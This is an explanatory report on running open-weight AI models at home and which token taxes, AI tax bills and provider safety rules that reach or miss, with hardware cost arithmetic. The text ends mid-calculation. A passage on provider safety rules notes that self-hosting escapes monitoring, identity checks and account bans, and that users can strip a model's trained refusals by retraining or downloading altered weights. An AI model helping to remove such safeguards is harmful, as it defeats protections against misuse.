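# Running open-weight AI models at home: what taxes and rules on AI sales can and cannot reach

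## What is local inference, and how does it resemble untaxed home production?

Local inference means running a trained AI model on hardware that the user owns, such as a phone, a laptop or a company's own servers. Most people who use AI instead send their questions over the internet to a company, which runs the model in a data centre and sends back answers, often for a subscription or a fee based on the amount of text. Many proposals to tax AI or make it safer rely on that company to add the tax to the bill, check who the customer is, or refuse a dangerous request. Someone who runs a model at home has no such company to deal with, much as a home brewer drinks beer without paying the excise that a brewery pays. Economists call what the brewer does home production.

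### Tokens, inference and weights

Inference means running a trained AI model to get an output. With a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, a small program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are often parts of words, and replaces each one with a number. The model puts those numbers through billions of multiplications to produce a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token. Training comes earlier, when a developer builds the model by adjusting it using enormous amounts of text.

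Each token of output takes another round of calculation, so providers commonly bill by the token. A token is a less fixed unit than a litre or a kilowatt-hour. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) note in *Position*, their case for research on taxing tokens, that the token count for the same sentence changes with the tokenizer and the language.

Training an AI model produces a very long list of numbers called weights, which the G7's digital ministers (2026) define as "the learned numerical parameters of an AI model produced through training". The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls and sells access to the model, while the developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a stricter definition of an open-weight model, which also requires the developer to supply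 the tokenizer, a full account of the model's architecture and enough code to run it.

The G7 ministers reserve the label "Open Weights AI" for models whose licence allows unrestricted use, modification and redistribution, and call models with commercial, geographical or other limits "Weights Available AI". This distinction matters much less to a tax office than to a company's lawyers, because the file runs the same way on a private computer under either licence. This report uses "open-weight" for both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that nobody can recall weights after their release.

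### What running a model involves

The main download is one very large file, or a set of them. Unlike an ordinary app, a language model is mostly weights and contains very little program code, according to freeCodeCamp's *Run and Customize LLMs Locally with Ollama*. The file size in bytes is the number of weights multiplied by the number of bits per weight, divided by eight. A model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 14 gigabytes. Rounding every weight to 4 bits reduces that to 3.5 gigabytes, with some loss of accuracy.

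The computer has to hold all of those weights in memory, but it may not use all of them for every token. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion weights. At 4 bits per weight, it fits in the 128 gigabytes of memory of a high-end Apple desktop. It uses no more than 20 billion weights for any one token, so it needs less calculation and power than its size suggests. The paper takes 20 billion active weights as the upper limit for a "local" model, though a company with its own servers can run much larger ones.

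Besides the weights, a user needs the tokenizer, some settings and a runtime, the program that loads the weights and does the calculations. *Open-weight AI models*, a guide for programmers, notes that someone who buys a model's output over the internet never has to think about these parts. Assembling them used to take some skill but now takes little, at least for one person on one machine. The instructions in Nous Research's *Local Models*, written for users of the company's Hermes software, have four steps: open the settings, click to install the runtime, choose a model from a catalogue and download it, then click "Use". After that, the model can run offline, and no outside company counts the tokens.

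Running a model takes more work for a business than for a person at home. SlashData, which surveys software developers, found that those who used open models complained most often about deployment and scaling, maintenance, and the management and cost of infrastructure. Legal duties also shift to the business. The law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* warns companies that hosting a model themselves makes them responsible for access controls, usage monitoring and safeguards against inappropriate content. A hosted provider would otherwise do much of this work, which many safety rules would require of a seller.

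### Four ways to get a model's output

Hosted inference means buying a model's output, either from the developer of a closed model or from a company that hosts an open-weight model. Self-hosting means running an open-weight model oneself, either on machines rented from a cloud company or on one's own. Local inference is self-hosting on one's own machines.

| Way to get the output | Who runs the model | What the user pays for | Who has a record of the use |
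|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model from its developer | The developer | Tokens or a subscription | The developer |
| Open-weight model from a paid host | The host | Tokens or a subscription | The host |
| Open-weight model on rented cloud machines | The user | Machine time | The user and, in outline, the cloud company |
| Open-weight model on the user's own hardware | The user | Hardware and electricity | The user, if anyone |

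Paid hosts exist because anyone with the right machines can offer the same open-weight model, and competition keeps their prices low. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* describes a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, by the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue. Between May and September 2025, closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones 23 cents. Prices and models have changed a good deal since, but customers of open-weight hosts still get a bill.

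Rented machines are a difficult case because the seller has each customer's name and address but charges for hours on a machine. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes companies that rent out computing power from companies that sell access to a ready-made model. A company that rents out machines has billing details and basic technical data about how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think it could probably tell training from inference and measure how much computing each customer used, but finer detail would generally require access to the customer's code and data. A percentage tax on the price per token could not be applied to the company's invoices, because they list no such price.

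"Open-weight" therefore does not mean "local", though readers can easily confuse the two in reports on the spread of open models. The cloud company Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests from other firms' software to AI providers. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that open-weight models accounted for 36% of the gateway's tokens in July 2026, up from 11% in April, and for 8.6% of the spending. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) quotes a later Vercel figure of 62% of tokens on August 22.

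None of that was home production. Vercel's July figures include four developers that sell the output of their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. All four are Chinese, and a government elsewhere might struggle to tax them, but they are sellers, and the traffic passed through an American company that counts it. Figures like these also leave out local use. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, an article from Mozilla.ai, makes this complaint about OpenRouter's data, in which small models seem to be losing ground. It argues that small models are the ones people can most easily run on ordinary computers, where OpenRouter cannot count them.

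### Why governments act through sellers

A point-of-sale control is a tax, identity check, usage limit or monitoring duty that the seller applies when it sells the service. One example is a token tax, and another would be a rule that AI providers must verify their customers, as banks do. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that such checks could in principle extend from companies that rent out computers for training to companies that sell inference, although checking many small automated requests is harder than checking a few large customers.

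Governments like to work through sellers partly because there are so few of them. Millions of people buy online from a great many traders, for example, and no tax office could follow them all to collect value-added tax. The OECD, in *The Role of Digital Platforms in the Collection of VAT/GST*, instead advises tax authorities on how to collect it through the "relatively limited number of platforms" that handle large shares of the trade and are able to comply.

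Sellers also keep records, which may matter more than how many sellers there are. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2009), in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, ask why most people in rich countries pay their taxes when few are audited and penalties are mild. Their explanation is third-party reporting, in which someone other than the taxpayer, such as an employer or a bank, gives information to the tax authority. A large firm needs accurate books to operate, and many of its employees know what is in them. If the firm and its staff agree to cheat, any one of those employees can expose the scheme out of anger, conscience, carelessness or hope of a reward, so the secret is less likely to hold as the number of employees grows. Kleven and colleagues cite American figures in which the evasion rate was 53.9% for income with little or no third-party reporting and under 5% for income with substantial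 reporting.

The same argument implies that having a seller to tax doesn't guarantee that the tax can be collected. Tax enforcement is weak for small family businesses, which can deal in cash and keep few records. A large AI company with thousands of staff and a card payment behind every account should therefore be much easier to tax than a three-person hosting business that takes cryptocurrency.

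Governments can also punish a seller. Because the seller has a business to lose, they can use that threat to make it enforce rules on its customers. Heim and colleagues point to airlines, which must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse them boarding, and to banks, which must verify customers and act against illicit transfers. A cloud company could likewise cut off a customer who broke the rules.

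Ansari distinguishes the developer who trains a model, the deployer who runs it and the user who asks it questions. A control at the point of sale requires the deployer to charge or monitor the user. In local inference, the person at home is both deployer and user, so the control would amount to telling people to tax and monitor themselves. Ansari rates twenty ways to govern inference, but bases the ratings on commercial providers and treats local use as a gap in their coverage.

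### Home production

The economic theory of this kind of activity goes back to Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*. Economists had tended to assume that firms produce and households consume. Becker treated the household as a producer too, a "small factory" that combines things it buys with its own time to make what it actually wants. In his notation, a household makes each such thing, *Z*, from market goods *x* and time *T*:

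*Z* = *f*(*x*, *T*)

For example, a household buys groceries because it wants a meal. The full cost of the meal is the price of the groceries plus the value of the cook's time, which Becker measures by what the cook could have earned instead. Equipment counts as well. For a refrigerator or a car, *x* stands for the services the machine yields, and the same applies to a computer that runs a language model.

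Suppose a restaurant meal costs $20. Cooking a similar one takes $8 of groceries and an hour that the cook values at $15, so the home-made version costs $23 and the cook eats out. If the government then puts a 20% tax on restaurant meals, eating out costs $24 and the cook stays home. The government collects nothing from this customer, and nobody has broken a law or hidden anything. The break-even tax is 15%, the rate at which the two meals cost the same. For AI, the break-even tax is the rate at which hosted inference costs a user as much as running a comparable model themselves.

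Becker's approach also suggests that this rate will vary widely between people. A lawyer who gives up billable hours to set up a model loses more income than a student who uses a free weekend. In *Leisure, Home Production and Work*, Reuben Gronau objected to treating all time at home alike, because chores and leisure respond differently to changes in people's circumstances. For a hobbyist who enjoys the work, an evening spent getting a new model to run may be closer to leisure, in which case the time spent is a small loss or even a benefit.

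A cook has to do the work again for every dinner, but a person who runs a model at home spends most of the money and effort at the start, on hardware and setup. After that, the model mainly needs electricity and an occasional update, so the average cost of an answer falls the more they use it.

### Which comparison fits which behaviour

Making alcohol at home for one's own use is the closest match to running a model on one's own device. The maker is also the drinker, no sale takes place, and the equipment is usually legal and has other uses. But a brewer needs fresh ingredients and several weeks for every batch, while a model file is not used up and can be copied perfectly. The history of home brewing may therefore understate how easily people could keep running models once they have started. Homemade alcohol sold to neighbours is a different case because it involves a seller, even if an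 unregistered one.

Buying from a foreign or unregistered host is more like buying smuggled tobacco than producing something at home. A smoker with untaxed cigarettes has bought them from someone who avoids the tax, either by bringing goods in from a place where it is lower or by staying out of the authorities' sight. Someone who moves from a taxed AI provider to a host abroad does much the same. Customs officers can open a lorry and seize cigarettes, whereas tokens arrive over an ordinary internet connection. A customer who pays a foreign host by card does leave a record at a bank, though.

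Hosting models in-house is closer to self-supply than to the informal economy. In self-supply, a firm produces something for its own use that it could have bought, as when a factory runs its own canteen or a shop keeps its own delivery vans. The informal economy is business done unregistered or off the books, whereas a company that installs its own AI servers is normally registered, keeps proper accounts and breaks no rule by doing so. The informal economy is still a useful comparison, but only for learning how taxes and firm size affect what businesses let the authorities see. A self-hosting company's accounts will show the servers, the electricity and the engineers' wages, but no purchase or sale of inference. If it rents the machines instead, the cloud company also has a record of the rental.

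## Which AI taxes and safety rules depend on a seller?

A government can still tax the payroll, electricity use and profit of a company that runs its own AI model. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) sorts American options by who would pay. Data-centre operators would pay ten of the taxes, including ones on property and electricity. Employers would pay four, such as a tax on layoffs, which would cost a firm the same whether it bought AI from a provider or ran its own. Another ten, including the token tax and a tax on AI revenue, apply to AI companies and their products. Self-hosting affects this last group most, because there is less to tax when users stop buying from those companies.

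Ramzanali, citing the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, writes that about three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. That revenue shrinks if AI does work that people are now paid to do, so American lawmakers are looking for new things to tax.

### A percentage on the provider's bill

Irwin and colleagues would add a percentage tax to what an AI provider charges for tokens. A 10% rate would raise 10 cents on $1 of tokens. The customer's country would collect the tax, so Greece or Argentina could tax tokens its residents buy from an American data centre. AI companies below some revenue threshold would pay nothing, which protects small firms but also leaves small hosts untaxed even though they are sellers.

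A provider could cheat by under-reporting its tokens. There is often more than one way to split the same text into tokens, so a provider could bill for one count and report a lower one. Many models also produce "reasoning" tokens that are hidden from the user, and a provider might secretly run a cheaper model than the one it charges for. Irwin and colleagues would make the cloud company whose machines run the model responsible for catching such cheating, in up to three stages.

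Enforcement of a token tax would begin with a black-box audit, which checks the token count without looking inside the model. The cloud company keeps its own log of what goes in and out, and the tax office compares that log with the provider's report. If that fails, the provider pays a norm tax, based on the average number of tokens that its type of model uses for a request in a given language. Irwin and colleagues borrow the idea of a norm tax from Norway. The last resort is a white-box audit, in which the provider has to show outside auditors how the model generated its tokens.

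Only the white-box audit would work today. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that reliable black-box audits and norm rates are unsolved research problems. They also expect white-box audits to be hard to write into law because of companies' intellectual property. The check also loses its independence when one company owns both the model and the data centre.

A percentage tax may need fewer of these measures than the paper suggests. If a provider bills its customers $50 million and the rate is 10%, it owes $5 million however anyone counts the tokens. Its invoices and card receipts will show the $50 million. Token counts matter much more for a tax of a fixed amount per token.

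The audits do not reach a firm that runs an open-weight model on its own servers. Irwin and colleagues call this "a core issue" for their scheme, which relies on the cloud company as a go-between. They suggest remedies such as an international register of advanced chips, but these are still research topics. If the firm rents machines instead, the cloud company can still act as the go-between, though it would have to start counting its customers' tokens.

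The proposal also taxes only final consumption, so someone who pays for a chatbot for their own use would owe the tax, but a business that buys a chatbot service from another business would not. This limit is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Irwin and colleagues present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, meant to weaken the incentive to replace workers with machines, and they worry about companies evading it by hiding their own AI from regulators. But a company that uses AI to make its products is not a final consumer, so it would owe nothing on tokens it bought openly and would have no tax to evade.

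If the tax covers business use, it has a serious gap because it misses firms that host their own models. If it covers only consumers, it does little to protect jobs and misses people who run a model on their own laptop.

### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

A bill in the US House of Representatives is meant to tax business use of AI. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it with two colleagues on 6 August 2026. U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), the official record of H.R. 10044, gives its purpose as "to impose a tax on artificial intelligence token usage". The revenue would pay for a new Work Protection Administration, which would fund jobs in areas such as childcare and housing.

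A company would work out two charges and pay the larger. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, gives the starting rates as 2% of the fair market value of the tokens a company processes and 3% of what it receives for AI services, including certain dealings with related companies. If *V* is the value of the tokens and *R* is the revenue, then:

tax = the larger of 0.02 × *V* and 0.03 × *R*

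A company that sells all its tokens at market value has *V* equal to *R*, so it pays the 3% charge. The token charge is larger only when *V* is more than 1.5 times *R*, which might happen if a company gave away much of its service. A company with $100 million of revenue and $200 million worth of tokens would owe $4 million on the tokens instead of $3 million on the revenue.

In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, Casar said there are two measures because AI companies could otherwise shrink their tax bill by changing what counts as a token. Three months earlier, in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Casar (2026) wanted to pair the token count with a measure of computing power and charge big corporations a higher rate than individual users.

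The starting rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5%, and they rise if it goes higher. According to PRIA, the bill measures unemployment using U-4, which also counts people who have given up looking for work. The tax would begin a year after the bill became law and would exempt some research and nonprofit uses.

The bill taxes a "covered person". According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026), this includes anyone who develops a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) or sells access to one. PRIA adds firms that modify such a model. This could matter for self-hosting because companies often adapt an open-weight model to their own data before using it.

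The reach of the token charge also depends on whether it applies to tokens a company sells or tokens it processes. Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the press release for the bill, refers to tokens companies sell, while PRIA refers to tokens processed. A firm that runs a model for its own staff sells no tokens but may process billions. If those count, a tax office could estimate their market value from what paid hosts charge for the same model, and could tax them even without a sale.

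The press release also describes a tax on companies that deploy open-weight models "to reduce workforce costs". PRIA leaves this tax out of its summary.

To collect this tax, the tax office would have to establish that a firm runs such a model and that the model is cutting the firm's wage bill. Suppose an insurer installs an open-weight model on its own servers to process claims. If it then dismisses 50 clerks, it presumably owes the tax. If it keeps every clerk and handles 50% more claims without hiring, it has also saved on wages, but nobody can point to a lost job. The payroll records that employers already file would show the dismissals but not the reason for them. Irwin and colleagues rate taxes on automation as hard to audit, and this tax would be too.

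Even so, the deployer charge gives the government a legal claim on businesses that host their own models, which most token taxes do not. It would not apply to people who run a model at home, because they have no workforce costs to reduce.

### Fixed charges, surcharges and deliberate exemptions

The investor Mark Cuban has proposed an AI tax that would deliberately leave out home users. Digital Today reported in May 2026 that commercial AI providers would pay less than 50 cents per million tokens, while open-source models and local inference on personal devices would be exempt to avoid holding back innovation. Cuban expects the tax to raise about $10 billion a year at first. That would require 20 quadrillion taxed tokens a year at 50 cents per million, and more at a lower rate.

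Cuban also sees the tax as a way to make providers use less electricity, since they could lower their tax bill by using fewer tokens per request. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, objected that providers already have enough reason to be efficient. He also predicted that the tax would make foreign models more attractive and that the government would build a system to track all AI use. Exempting personal devices would partly address the concern about tracking, because officials would have no reason to look at what people run at home, but it would not address the concern about foreign models.

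This plan would miss far more than home use if the exemption for open-source models includes open-weight models offered by paid hosting services.

Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, prefers a percentage tax. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that DuckDuckGo was willing to pay a 10% tax on its use of AI tokens. Weinberg (2026) argues for collecting a token tax now and deciding later exactly how to spend it. Irwin and colleagues would probably exempt much of what DuckDuckGo buys, because it uses tokens to build a service for other people.

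A fixed charge raises the price of cheap tokens by a larger percentage than the price of expensive ones, while a 10% surcharge raises both by 10%. At the average prices on OpenRouter in mid-2025, a 50-cent charge would have added 27% to the price of a closed model's tokens and 217% to the price of an open model's, if the tax had applied to both.

Someone who self-hosts would pay no tax under either design, because the 10% tax applies to a provider's bill and the 50-cent tax applies to tokens a provider sells. According to Osmonbekov, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model usage. That tax would not reach self-hosting either, because no provider earns revenue from the usage.

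### Should the tax fall on consumers or on businesses?

Korinek and Lockwood make the main economic case for taxing only final consumption, in *The Future of Tax Policy*, a Brookings paper from January 2026. They begin with how much a government can raise from labour. Irwin and colleagues reproduce their formula for the most that taxes on labour can bring in as a share of GDP:

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

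Here *α* is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and *ε* describes how strongly the taxable labour base responds to tax. With an illustrative *ε* of 0.5, the ceiling is about 46% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income and about 18% when capital receives 80%. If capital received all income, taxes on labour would raise nothing.

People would still buy things, however, so Korinek and Lockwood would shift towards taxing consumption. That could include AI services sold to final users, but they would not tax AI that businesses use to produce something else. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* quotes them comparing a tax on computing resources to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution".

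Taxing inputs can waste resources without raising revenue. Suppose a bookkeeping firm can do a job with $100 of tokens or $105 of staff time, so it buys the tokens. A 10% token tax raises their price to $110, and the firm uses staff instead. The job now takes $5 more of society's resources, and the government collects nothing from the tax. The economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees argued more generally that governments should let firms choose the cheapest way to produce and then tax the final product.

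The same example describes self-hosting if the firm's alternative to buying tokens is running its own servers instead of using staff time. A tax on tokens that businesses buy gives firms a reason to run their own models, and exempting businesses removes that reason. A value-added tax on the finished bookkeeping would then raise the same amount whether the firm bought its tokens, made them itself or hired a clerk.

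The best reply to Korinek and Lockwood is that taxes already distort the firm's choice. Employers pay payroll tax on workers and nothing similar on software, which Casar calls "functionally a tax break" for automating a job. Suppose $10 of the $105 for staff time is payroll tax. Without the tax, the clerk's work costs $95, so the firm made the wasteful choice when it bought $100 of tokens. A 10% token tax would correct that by raising the price of the tokens to $110, above the $105 for staff time.

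A token tax fails to correct the distortion caused by payroll taxes if the firm can avoid the token tax by self-hosting. Cutting payroll taxes would correct the distortion wherever the AI runs, and no AI seller would have to collect anything. But the government would also lose revenue, which was its original worry.

### The case against compute taxes

In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Albrecht (2026) attacks taxes on computing in general. Albrecht distinguishes a tax on the stock of equipment, such as chips and data centres, from a tax on the flow of output, such as tokens. Most of the criticism concerns equipment. Albrecht argues that taxing it discourages the investment that makes AI cheaper, and that workers bear the cost through lower wages if investors can easily move their money elsewhere. Albrecht is milder about a tax on tokens that exempts businesses, but regards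 it as an ordinary sales tax that shouldn't be called a "compute tax".

Albrecht also doubts that a compute tax would raise enough. Spending on computing is small next to the whole economy, so a government would need a very high rate to fund large payments to the public. The loss from people changing their behaviour to avoid a tax grows roughly with the square of the rate, so a 30% tax causes about a hundred times as much loss as a 3% tax. Albrecht quotes Korinek, who expects a compute tax to bring in only "a little bit of money". Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings share the doubt.

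Supporters of H.R. 10044 have a good answer to the concern that the tax may raise too little money. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University whom Rep. Greg Casar quotes in the press release, accepts that it will raise little if AI does not replace many workers, but in that case the government will not need much either. If AI does replace them, people will buy far more of it and the tax will raise more. This answer is less convincing when applied to the tax's rates, which go up when unemployment rises. Firms would therefore have the most to gain from avoiding the tax just when the government most needed the money.

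Albrecht also objects that computing can move to Canada, the Gulf states or anywhere else with cheap electricity and low taxes. This is a serious problem for a tax on data centres, but less so for the token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose, because that tax depends on where the customer is. A provider with customers in Ohio would still owe it after moving its data centre to Canada. But the tax would no longer apply if those customers started running the model at home.

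The most important objection for self-hosting is that it is hard to define what to tax. Albrecht asks whether a law would cover a graphics chip rendering a video game or a phone correcting someone's spelling. A narrow definition lets firms avoid the tax by relabeling what they do, while a broad one taxes everything with a processor. A token tax can avoid this problem when there is a provider whose sales can be taxed. Running a model on a laptop involves no such sale, so lawmakers would have to decide which of the laptop's calculations to tax.

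A newer Senate bill shows how awkward such definitions can be. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) reported in September that Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, had proposed using taxes on technology companies to help workers through job losses. Leahey (2026) quotes a Bloomberg Tax column noting that the bill puts a price on "computational processing" and defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of data. At about four bytes per token, that is roughly 2,500 tokens of English text. A 2-megabyte photograph would be 200 units, though file size is a very poor measure of how much computing a model did with the file.

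### Safety rules that providers apply

A tax office can work from the total on a customer's bill, but safety rules require the provider to know who the customer is or what they are asking for.

Providers check identity and age when someone opens an account or asks for a riskier feature. They may ask for a payment card or an official document, or estimate the person's age from a photograph or how they use the service. A website that distributes open-weight models could check people too, but only at the download. After that, anyone who has the file can copy it to another computer, and a 14-year-old can use a model that an adult downloaded.

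A provider can monitor for misuse while customers use the model by passing each request and answer through a classifier, a smaller program that estimates how likely the text is to be harmful. The provider can then block the answer or send the case to its staff. From its records, it can also notice patterns that no single request would reveal, such as several accounts each asking for one part of the same malicious program.

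When a model runs on the user's own computer, nobody else sees the requests. The model may still refuse some of them, because developers train models to turn down dangerous requests and the effects of that training are in the weights. But the user can change the weights with further training, or download a version that someone else has changed. Unlike a person at home, a business has its own reasons to care what its employees do with a model.

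An account ban cuts a customer off after the provider finds misuse. Its effect depends on what the customer can use instead. A fraudster who only needs fluent emails loses little, since a small open-weight model can write them, but someone who needs the most capable closed model for a difficult attack on a computer network loses more. A ban cannot remove anything from the customer's own machine.

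Under restricted release, the developer decides who gets the model at all. It may keep its most capable model to itself, or give access only to customers it has vetted, such as security teams that will use the model to find and fix flaws. People can't get around this restriction by self-hosting, because they can't run a model without its weights. The restriction fails if someone steals the weights, and it loses its purpose once another developer publishes an open-weight model with the same abilities. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer restrict who gets that model.

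| Control | Who applies it | What is left under self-hosting |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage token tax on final consumers (Irwin and colleagues) | The AI provider, with checks by the cloud company | Nothing on the user's own hardware; on rented machines, the cloud company could in principle count tokens |
| Main charge in H.R. 10044 | The developer or seller of the model | No revenue to tax; perhaps the value of tokens processed, if in-house use counts |
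| Deployer charge in H.R. 10044 | The firm that runs an open-weight model to cut workforce costs | The legal duty remains, but officials must find the model and link it to lower wage costs; home users owe nothing |
| Cuban's fixed charge per million tokens | The commercial AI provider | Nothing on personal devices, by design |
| Weinberg's 10% tax on token use | The AI provider, through the customer's bill | Nothing, because there is no bill |
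| Value-added tax on finished goods and services | Every registered business | The tax on whatever a self-hosting firm sells; nothing on a person's private use |
| Identity and age checks | The AI provider | At most a check at the download, which copying defeats |
| Monitoring for misuse | The AI provider | A company's monitoring of its own staff; at home, only the model's trained refusals, which users can remove |
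| Account bans | The AI provider | Loss of the provider's closed models, but not of any model the user has downloaded |
| Restricted release | The developer | Full effect until someone steals the weights or publishes a comparable open-weight model |

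## What does it cost to run a model yourself instead of buying its output?

People who already own a suitable computer can often run a model for less than the pre-tax price of buying its output, because their main new expense is electricity. If they have to buy the computer, they may pay several times that price unless they run the model for much of the day.

### Memory, precision and speed

To run a model, a computer needs enough memory for the model's weights and its context, the text it is working on. Qwen3.8 27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, has 27 billion weights. At 4 bits per weight, they take up about 17 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*. That is more than the 13.5 gigabytes they would take at exactly 4 bits each, because 4-bit files usually keep some weights at higher precision. *Qwen3.8-27B requirements*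 (Popular AI, 2026) says a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory is enough for the 4-bit version and 32 is comfortable, and suggests 72 for the full 16-bit version.

Lower precision also makes a model faster, because the computer has fewer bytes to read. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, Knoop and Holtmann (2026) measured this on an RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card. Going from 16 bits to a 4-bit format raised the output of an 8-billion-weight model from 260 to 411 tokens a second and cut the energy per token by 41%. The model's score on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.3% to 75.1%. A 12-billion-weight model lost about four points on the same test.

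To produce each token, the computer has to read every weight the model uses for that token. The speed at which it can read them, its memory bandwidth, therefore puts a rough ceiling on how fast one user gets an answer:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the weights used per token

Nvidia's GB10, a chip for small AI desktops, reads 273 gigabytes a second, which limits it to about 16 tokens a second if it reads 17 gigabytes of weights for each token. The RTX 5090 reads about 1,800 gigabytes a second, so its limit is about 106. Some software exceeds these limits by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them all in one pass. Long inputs slow generation, and Knoop and Holtmann found that doubling the context length roughly halved output speed and doubled the energy per token.

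Models that use only a small fraction of their weights for each token need plenty of memory but much less bandwidth than models of the same size that use them all. Qwen3.8 Flash-Next has 180 billion weights and uses 6 billion for each token. RigBase's *Best home rig for Qwen3.8 Flash-Next*, a collection of measured speeds, puts the 4-bit file at about 110 gigabytes and lists a result of 68.8 tokens a second on a 128-gigabyte machine with an AMD Strix Halo chip. That is several times the speed of the much smaller 27B model on a similar machine, because the 27B model uses all of its weights for each token.

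### Why hosts can produce tokens more cheaply

A host can batch requests, which means reading the weights once to produce the next token for many customers. In Knoop and Holtmann's tests, an RTX 5090 produced 889 tokens a second in total when handling 16 requests at once, and 1,683 when handling 64. Each user's speed fell from about 58 tokens a second to 28, which is still faster than most people read, and the energy per token fell by 35%.

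Small desktops gain from batching too. *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports StorageReview's tests of several. The fastest for a single user, a $3,999.99 Corsair, produced 19.8 tokens a second. An ASUS machine handling eight requests at once produced 40 in total, or five for each request. Batching helps someone running several AI agents at once, but not someone having one conversation.

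Hosts will charge less for work that can wait, because it helps them keep their machines busy. Doubleword, which hosts open-weight models, charges $3.00 per million output tokens for Qwen3.8 27B in real time and $1.50 if the customer can wait up to 24 hours.

A host can also keep its machines busy for more of the day, since its customers don't all use them at the same time. A home machine that generates text for 2.4 hours a day is idle 90% of the time, though its owner has paid full price for it.

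Knoop and Holtmann claim that self-hosting costs between $0.001 and $0.04 per million tokens in electricity, 40 to 200 times less than cheap hosted models. Batching, or processing many requests together, explains why these costs are so low. The lowest figures come from a small model answering 128 or more short requests at once. A business with a busy customer-service bot might get close to those costs, but one person at home would not.

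### The cost of a million tokens

The cost of self-hosting has two main parts:

cost per million tokens = *H* / *Q* + *E*

*H* is the yearly cost of the hardware, *Q* is the number of tokens it produces in a year, in millions, and *E* is the electricity cost per million tokens.

Suppose a machine costs $3,000 and lasts three years, so *H* is $1,000. It draws 0.4 kilowatts while working and produces 40 tokens a second, and electricity costs $0.17 per kilowatt-hour. Generating a million tokens takes just under seven hours and uses 2.8 kilowatt-hours, so *E* is about $0.47.

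In constant use, the machine would produce 1,261 million tokens a year, and the hardware would add $0.79 per million tokens, for a total of $1.26 per million. At 10% use, it would produce 126 million tokens, and the hardware would add $7.93 per million, for a total of $8.40. Even 10% use, about 346,000 tokens a day, is heavy for one person.

Real machines vary widely in price around this example. *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (Voltgrid News, 2026) gives the November price of GMKtec's EVO-X2, which has the same graphics processor as the Strix Halo machine in RigBase's list. At the cheap end, *Three 'e-waste' Nvidia V100s hit 100 tokens per second* (Downing, 2026) describes a $1,042 computer built around three used data-centre cards. The table applies the formula to these machines and the Corsair, keeping the example's three-year life, electricity price and power draw of 0.4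 kilowatts. The power draw is an assumption and is probably too high for the small desktops.

| Machine and model | Price | Tokens per second | Electricity per million tokens | Hardware per million, constant use | Hardware per million, 10% use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | $3,000 | 40 | $0.47 | $0.79 | $7.93 |
| Corsair desktop, Qwen3.8 27B | $4,000 | 19.8 | $0.95 | $2.14 | $21.35 |
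| GMKtec EVO-X2, Qwen3.8 Flash-Next | $3,500 | 68.8 | $0.27 | $0.54 | $5.38 |
| Three used V100 cards, Qwen 3.6 35B | $1,042 | 100 | $0.19 | $0.11 | $1.10 |

Hardware costs more than electricity for every new machine at 10% use, usually by a wide margin, so the price of electricity matters less than one might expect. Knoop and Holtmann use $0.12 per kilowatt-hour for American businesses and about $0.27 for European ones. At those prices, the electricity in the example would cost $0.33 or $0.75 per million tokens.

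The same arithmetic applies to a company's servers. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts the cost of a system with eight Nvidia B300 processors at $1.013 million over five years, including power, cooling and maintenance. That is about $0.0063 a second, whether or not anyone is using the system. A million tokens cost $0.63 if the company's staff keep it producing 10,000 tokens a second, and $6.33 if it averages 1,000.

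### The break-even tax

The break-even tax is the self-hosting cost divided by the hosted price, minus one. A fair comparison needs the hosted price of the same model. OpenRouter's *Qwen* listing for Qwen3.8 27B showed 23 hosts in late November, charging between $0.449 and $3.20 per million output tokens. The average price customers actually paid, weighted by each host's share of tokens, was about $2.08.

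Now take two people with the machine from the worked example, each using it 10% of the time to run this model. One bought it years ago to play games and would keep it anyway. The money is spent whatever happens, so the owner counts only the $0.47 of electricity:

0.47 / 2.08 − 1 = −77%

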